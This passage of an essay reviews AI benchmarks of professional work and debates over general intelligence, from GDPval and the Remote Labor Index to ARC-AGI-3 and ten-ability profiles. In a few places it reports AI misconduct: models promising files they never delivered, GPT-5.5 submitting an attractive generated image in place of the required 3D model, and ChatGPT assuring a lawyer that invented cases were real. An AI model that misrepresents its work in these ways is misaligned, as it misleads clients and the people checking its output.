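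Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but could also search the casebook. In August 2025 the professors compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one in each pair they would rather give a student. Some pairs contained answers from both AI systems. When a professor's answer was paired with an AI answer, the professors chose the AI answer about 75% of the time.

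Each of the 16 judges preferred the AI answers at least 56% of the time. On average, they flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI systems, so the systems were roughly level with the best professor in the group and far ahead of the typical one.

The conditions suited the models. To imitate a conversation in office hours, the researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare with a professor who has hours to write and can use a law library. Longer answers also tended to win, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the professors' sample answers. Differences in length, structure, tone and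 other features of style explained only part of the models' lead.

Memory of famous cases doesn't seem to explain the models' results either. Gemini won 74% of comparisons on questions about invented facts, almost as many as the 77% it won on questions about cases and statutes. The models did about as well on questions that rested on a misunderstanding a good teacher would correct.

But a student who asks a clear question has already worked out part of the problem. The study didn't test whether a model could get a confused student to explain what was puzzling them, or notice a legal issue that nobody had raised, which GPT-4 had struggled to do on the Stetson property exam. The judges also stated their preferences rather than measuring what students learned. The headline of Stanford Law School's article, "AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study", is therefore too broad. Julian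 Nyarko, who led the research, says in the article that his team isn't recommending "wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

### A day's work with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. The tasks come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose about five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Some of these occupations could include substantial physical work, but the benchmark tests only the digital part.

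Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, a finished product made by a professional, and often reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client, using a price list and international standards that the model must look up. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

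For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with the human work without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% of its work judged at least as good as the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Graders preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie.

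Professionals often differ on these judgements of quality, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could also sometimes guess the source of the work, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, they rated its work usable but weaker than the human version. In 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, they found its work unfit for use, including roughly 3% where it would have been catastrophic, such as when it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Catastrophic work would make up under 2% of all GPT-5's tasks, which may still be too many for a hospital or a bank. The researchers didn't rate the professionals' own failures in the same way,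 so it is unclear how much safer the human work was.

Many of the faults would hardly show up on a bar exam. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't provide it, or didn't use the data they were given.

Like an exam question, a GDPval request contains the full context. To test how much this mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure, how to approach the problem or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees often have to work out missing context or ask a colleague for it. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

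### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that clients had, in most cases, already paid for. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, advertisements and data analysis. Each comes with the instructions, the client's files and the work the freelancer delivered. The average project took 29 hours and cost 633 dollars, although half took less than 12 hours and cost no more than 200 dollars.

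Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of AI work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decided. In October 2025, the best system was Manus, an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself using software tools). It passed on 2.5% of projects, which were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 passed on 1.7%.

The most common problem with the AI deliverables was poor quality, which affected 46% of them. Many were incomplete (36%) or included corrupted files (about 18%). One client wanted an eight-minute video, but the AI's version was eight seconds long. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites.

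The models did poorly partly because of how the researchers ran them. Brand and Burnham report that in the first round, the models had one hour for the whole project and a computer that lacked much of the relevant software. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, has since improved. In the newest tests, the models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

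With this better equipment, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5.) The previous record was 4.2%. Because the models and the harness changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gain. Fable 5 outscored Opus 4.8 in the same type of harness, which suggests that the model made a difference, but Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, to cover its higher prices.

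The remaining failures are less crude. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too roughly designed for a professional jeweller. The Center for AI Safety's report shows three of Fable 5's projects and says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished work. Newer models have come out since, so the current best score could well be higher.

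### Why the scores are so far apart

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with a professional's, but their top scores in February 2026 were 74% and 4% respectively. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its top score was 30%.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
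|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Professionals wrote them and made them harder for models | Mostly projects that freelancers had already sold |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Design, 3D models, video and audio |
| Files supplied | Those the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Those the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
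| Judge | Professionals | An AI model with a marking scheme | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The type of output probably explains much of the gap. GDPval mostly tests research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index tests work that someone has to look at or listen to, and it excludes work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a website. A floor plan, a furniture layout and a picture of the finished room also have to match. In one early failure, the same house looked different from one view to the next.

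The evidence is mixed on whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. A model can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't use METR's method of summarising a model's ability by the length of task it can complete.

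Missing information can't explain the gap either, because both benchmarks supply nearly everything the task requires. APEX-Agents is a better guide to the effect of disorder, because its tasks come with duplicates, half-finished documents and files about other clients. In one task, the model must determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains material on another client and on privacy laws from elsewhere. Even a model that could answer the same question in an exam has to find the relevant papers first. However, the low scores on APEX-Agents don't prove that disorder was the problem, since its designers also deliberately made the tasks harder.

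In all three benchmarks, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, with no client who changes their mind. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, because it requires talking to the client, and project management, because it requires a team. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could score 100% on it and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Brand and Burnham expect that models with near-perfect scores would lead professionals to spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, but would not replace whole professions.

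*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ability mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once. For the study, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI work on over 6,000 text-based tasks taken from US descriptions of occupations. There was little sign of the sudden jumps in professional skill that results from the Remote Labor Index might suggest. Scores on that index, which has far fewer tasks, almost quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

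The two results are compatible. If the quality of AI work rises steadily, many projects may fall just short of what a client would accept and then meet that standard at about the same time. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, evaluators found newer models generally better than older ones, even though nearly all of the models' work failed. Mertens and colleagues also limited their study to text tasks that language models could attempt, so their findings may not hold for 3D design.

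### The cost of checking

An exam candidate doesn't have to worry about the examiner's time, but an employer who gives work to a model has to pay someone to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much this matters. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews its work, and starts again from scratch if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is then:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

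M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, w the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On the 220 tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional 39% of the time:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

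GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 1.12 times as fast once checking and repairs were included. A professional using GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have finished sooner without it.

Better models save more time, but the time needed to review their work limits the savings. If GPT-5's work had always been good enough, the professional would still have spent 109 minutes reviewing it, and the work would have gone about 3.6 times as fast. The estimate is pessimistic in that it assumes the professional redoes work that was usable but not as good as their own, and leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work. It is optimistic in that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

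Models can do some of the checking themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting them, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The instruction and a few other changes, including choosing the best of four attempts, together raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

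Without a human judge, though, it is easy to overestimate the quality of AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and know how to use the program to catch this.

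The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, which helps interpret a later result from the Stanford research. Salinas and colleagues had an AI model judge answers from newer systems, after confirming that it usually agreed with the majority of the professors. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the average professor. Short written answers are easier to judge than 3D models, so these rankings are probably broadly right, but the size of the newer systems' lead is less certain.

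Human verdicts have weaknesses too. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on each verdict and agreed 94% of the time. That agreement is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.94). The figure will be more informative once models pass more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

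### When people rely on a model

The benchmarks test models that work alone, but most clients and patients would use a model by talking to it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but the people who consulted them named one in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the control group.

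The models evidently had the medical knowledge, so the problem was partly how people used them. People left out symptoms, or didn't recognise the right answer among several suggestions. But the models also fell short, because a good doctor asks about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned. Medical exam questions rarely test this, since they usually list the important symptoms. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

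Trained users seem to get more from AI. Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both systems made students substantially more productive on most tasks and improved their work. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included more invented material. Those who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, included about as much invented material as students without AI.

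Looking up sources doesn't remove the problem. When Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools in 2024, the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Salinas and colleagues think such studies reached more negative conclusions than theirs partly because they scored accuracy instead of asking experts to choose between two answers, and didn't test reasoning models. A lawyer would want to know both how accurate the answers are and which ones experts prefer, since the better of two answers can still cite a case that doesn't exist.

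Invented cases have already appeared in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 rulings from around the world that dealt with material invented by AI, many involving people who represented themselves.

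In each of these incidents, the model invented a case, which is a failure of ability, and a person filed it without looking it up, which is a failure of use. A multiple-choice exam would reveal neither, because candidates don't have to cite anything. Written tests reveal more. Models' answers to the Japanese bar exam, for example, contained false citations.

The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers because they were responsible for what they had filed. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people in court, so the absence of AI lawyers is not evidence that models lack the ability. Changing those rules would make it legal for a model to take clients, but would not make it better at identifying what a client had forgotten to mention.

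## Does success across many tests amount to general intelligence?

A model that passes the bar exam may just be good at bar exams. That is much harder to say of a model that also does well in medicine, mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, because people usually recognise general intelligence in one another by broad success. By that standard, the leading models of 2026 have a fair claim to general intelligence. They could meet that standard without matching people in every mental ability. In a 2025 profile of ten abilities, GPT-5 got full marks for two and none for storing new memories.

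### The argument from breadth

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that success across many tests does amount to general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson explains their reasoning in an article for the university.

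They define general intelligence by breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They don't require a mind to know everything or master every field, because people don't have to do so to count as generally intelligent. They also don't require it to work the way a human brain does or to exceed human ability, which would make it a superintelligence.

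Chen, Belkin and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, people chat by text and guess whether they are talking to a machine. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego reported that judges in one such test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier, expert performance, asks for gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current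 LLMs do too."

The argument is strong because it only applies the same standard to models and people. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name a requirement that models fail and ordinary people meet, and several popular candidates don't work. Requiring a body, for example, fails because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The reply to the objection that models invent facts is less convincing. Chen, Belkin and colleagues point out that people have false memories and biases too, which is true, but few lawyers accidentally make up a court decision and cite it.

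Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compare that year's language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. They find the models general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of data they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to take instructions.

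They put most weight on the last of these. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a language model can attempt any task that someone can describe, including tasks that its designers never thought of and that weren't in its training data. In one of their examples, a user explains that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and then asks for some.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023) concedes that passing a law exam means less for a model than for a person, because developers often tune a model narrowly to the question types on the test. It bases its case instead on the broader claim that models perform competently at almost any information task that people can do, can express in language and can score. That claim was generous in 2023, when GPT-4 solved none of ten recent programming problems that were meant to be easy. It fits the models of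 2026 better, but it covers only tasks that can be scored, which leaves out a lot of professional judgement.

Passing ten exams is stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing one only if the exams require different abilities, a limit that neither article fully addresses. Law, medicine and accounting exams cover different facts, but they all tend to supply the relevant information, set definite questions and finish within hours. A model that is bad at noticing what a client has left out could therefore pass all of them.

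### Has the standard moved?

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the standard example of chess, which people treated as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, when it suddenly mattered much less. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute part of the resistance to a wish to keep something special for humanity. They and Belkin both draw a comparison with Copernicus, who moved humans from the centre of the universe, and Belkin adds one with Darwin.

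But sometimes people change the standard because they have learned something about the test. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad reasoning ability to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor proxy for that ability. The bar exam similarly lost some of its value as a test when GPT-4 passed it and then failed to spot basic issues in property law. AI enthusiasts have also misjudged progress. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Marcus (2023) recalled that Marvin Minsky apparently expected researchers to solve computer vision in a single summer in the 1960s.

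Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish criticisms of what a system can do from criticisms of how it works, and they reject the second kind. They say that if a system can pass a well-made test, how it was built shouldn't matter, and if the test isn't good enough, someone should improve it. Their complaint is fair against a sceptic who won't say what result would count.

Vannacci (2026) makes a criticism of this second kind in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature to Chen, Belkin and colleagues. He argues that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require showing that the mechanism can't fully account for what the system does, which no test score could do. The argument also seems to make intelligence depend on ignorance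 of how a system works, because a complete scientific account of the brain would then show that people aren't intelligent either. Calling the mechanism "known" is also a strong claim, since Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Two other replies accept the evidence but question the label. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so models can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds it somewhat useful to call a model like Claude Opus 4.6 "AGI", because doing so stresses how much more general it is than earlier AI. But he thinks the label causes confusion, since most people use it for a system that outperforms skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and current models are far above people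 in some respects and below them in others.

### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, set out his standard for intelligence before language models could pass the bar exam. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. If one person reaches a certain level at chess after 100 games and another needs 10,000, they are equally good at chess, but the first learned more efficiently.

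His measure is how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Tasks count for more when they differ more from anything the system has practised. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses the same idea to define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

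The argument from breadth is incomplete because every item in the three tiers is a skill, and a list of skills can't show whether a model learned them from a few examples or from millions.

The first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use small grids of coloured squares. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, shapes scattered across the first grid of each pair might all sit at the bottom of the second. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. The large amount of text a model was trained on should therefore help it little.

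For a while the results fit Chollet's argument well. GPT-5 missed one question on a recent law school admission test, but *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that it solved only about 10% of ARC-AGI-2 with a high level of reasoning, and that its more expensive Pro version solved about 18%.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level.

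### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two top scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from how the harness managed the model's memory.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

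| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raised the score, although Astra did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning barely changed the score, and every run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's set-up than at full effort in the standard one.

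On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 62.7% for Astra. News outlets, including TNW, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already reported that Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. With those settings, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

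TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit, because the model had to be good enough to make use of its memory. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and only lets the model keep and reuse its own work. If the tripling applied to Sol's 7.8%, the same features would have raised that model's score to about 23%, far below 99.9%.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter score seems at least as fair for comparing a model with people, since a human player doesn't lose their train of thought after every move.

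In that set-up, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI in this way, but it now says the prediction was wrong for the leading models. Once these models have worked out the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as a person. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

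In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it built small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added one for the rules of combat, one to predict the guards' patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize doesn't compare those results with people's scores, because its human players had no such tools.

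### What remains of the skill objection

In its simplest form, the objection was that models can only do what they have practised, so they would fail at unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was made to test that, and Astra passed. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained it on many similar games, but each game has its own rules, and Astra worked them out in fewer actions than most people.

A narrower form of the objection still applies, because the test counts only the model's actions in the game, while Chollet's measure also includes its experience from training. A person who learns a new game in 50 moves draws on one lifetime of experience, while Astra was trained on more text than anybody could read. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by using games that require only core knowledge. But if models learned from their training how to explore unfamiliar games in general, the action count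 would leave out that training entirely. How much this matters is debatable, because people also inherit a great deal from evolution that isn't counted, and an employer would care more about how quickly a system learns the job than about how it became a quick learner.

Efficiency can also be measured in money, and people do well by that measure. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses, while each of its runs with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The figures aren't directly comparable because a run covers many games. Most of the human fee was for people's time.

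The test's narrow scope is a more serious limit. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended problems of the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. In September, it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. The caveat came before the result, so ARC Prize didn't move its standard. But it is now working on a fourth kind of test, which may measure whether AI can improve itself or come up with open-ended innovations, and few people could pass a demanding test of either.

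The games also don't test lasting memory. Astra learns the rules of a game within a session, with a harness that keeps its reasoning available. A person who learned the same game on Monday would still know most of it on Friday, without anyone storing their notes and giving them back. Todd thinks some of the gaps between current models and AGI are in the models' own skills, and he rejects the common claim that they already have the raw intelligence and only lack the right software around them. Even if that claim were true, he thinks, an AGI whose supporting software nobody has built doesn't exist yet. OpenAI has built that software for these games, but the same approach would have to handle much more during a year in a law firm, where the system would need to remember clients, colleagues and its own past mistakes.

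### Do models have a general factor?

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles with shapes, although the two tasks have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, usually written *g*. They estimate it by factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests.

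People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is part of the reason we can reasonably infer from a few good exam results that somebody will cope with other mental work. If language models had a general factor like this too, their success across many tests would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that models' scores on different tests are interrelated, though the title of their paper asks whether this indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Hendrycks and colleagues cite this paper and Ren and colleagues (2024) for the finding that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training.

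That finding suggests a less exciting explanation. Larger training runs include more law, more mathematics and more code, so they could improve all three even if nothing connects them inside the model. Suppose a model's scores are the sum of two parts:

law score = C + L

maths score = C + M

C is the benefit of a larger training run, while L and M are separate talents that have nothing to do with each other. If C has a variance of 4 across models, and L and M have a variance of 1 each, the correlation between the two scores is:

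4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though, by construction, the size of the training run is the only thing that helps with both law and mathematics. The correlation would disappear among models that had the same amount of training, so researchers could learn more by comparing such models than by pooling small ones with large ones. Scores would also look more connected than they are because developers tend to work on all the popular benchmarks at once, and because many models are modified copies of the same few originals.

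Similar doubts apply to people, since good health and schooling could raise many scores together. A general factor describes how scores vary and doesn't by itself identify a cause. *Turing cycles* warns that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people treat intelligence as one thing because they can put one number on it.

Even a real general factor in models wouldn't establish human-level ability. It would predict that a model which beats other models at law will probably beat them at mathematics too, but not that either score is close to a person's. Factor analysis also couldn't reveal anything about an ability that every model lacks, because if all of them score zero, there is no variation to analyse. When researchers scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one ability at a time, they found an ability that both models lacked.

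### Ten abilities in place of one

Hendrycks and colleagues scored both models on the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. They split each ability's 10 points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning, and one for adapting to unstated rules.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
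|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, and adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Mostly sounds, images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Mainly invented facts |
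| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, among others |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The profile explains much about the exam results. A written exam relies mostly on the first four abilities. GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points on those and 21 of 60 on the rest.

The tests of memory storage are ordinary requests, such as asking the system to name a person it met yesterday or to format a balance sheet to the standard discussed earlier in the week. Neither model got any credit on these tests. On retrieval, both could list ideas quickly but failed on accuracy. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

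Products built on models often work around these gaps. A developer can feed the whole history of a project back into the model each time, or have it search a database before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and they argue that feeding in the history is expensive and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Defenders of the models could answer that people keep diaries and look things up too. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the models' lack of memory to amnesia. People with severe amnesia can often still reason and converse well, and it would be odd to deny that they are intelligent, but most of them couldn't do a lawyer's job. The models' lack of memory is therefore better evidence that they can't replace professionals than that they aren't intelligent.

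Both totals are out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so 57% does not describe current AI. Astra's games are probably relevant to two of the skills where GPT-5 lost points: induction and adapting to unstated rules. Full marks for both would raise the total by only three points, to 60%. Someone who agrees with Chollet that learning new rules is the core of intelligence would find that absurdly low, but Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth.

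They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and the total depends on the choice. Dropping speed, which matters little for many purposes, would raise GPT-5's score to 60%. Doubling the weight of memory storage and shrinking the others in proportion would lower it to about 51%.

There are further objections to the framework:

- The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% means mastery of everything tested, not merely having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points in calculus or music, so this is open to the complaint from San Diego about standards that individual people don't meet.
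- The ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores. A machine's abilities may divide up differently, so that a puzzle which tests reasoning in a person might test recall in a model.
- People have to do much of the scoring by judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, which makes the test harder to memorise, but two graders could arrive at different totals.
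- The examples are in English and assume a particular culture.

Google DeepMind has since proposed its own framework. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the tests, because they think the field lacks tools for measuring general intelligence in practice.

### What an average can hide

The most technical dispute about the profile concerns how to combine the ten scores. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by ten:

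(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The first number makes the system look close to general intelligence, while the second makes it look as if it has no general ability at all. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn, with almost the same example, that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

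Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean is wrong in principle, because it lets excellence in one ability make up for the absence of another. In people, he argues, abilities depend on each other, and a severe weakness in one usually impairs the rest. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of p give low scores more influence on the result, which approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and becomes the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using the first version of the profile, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, he gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

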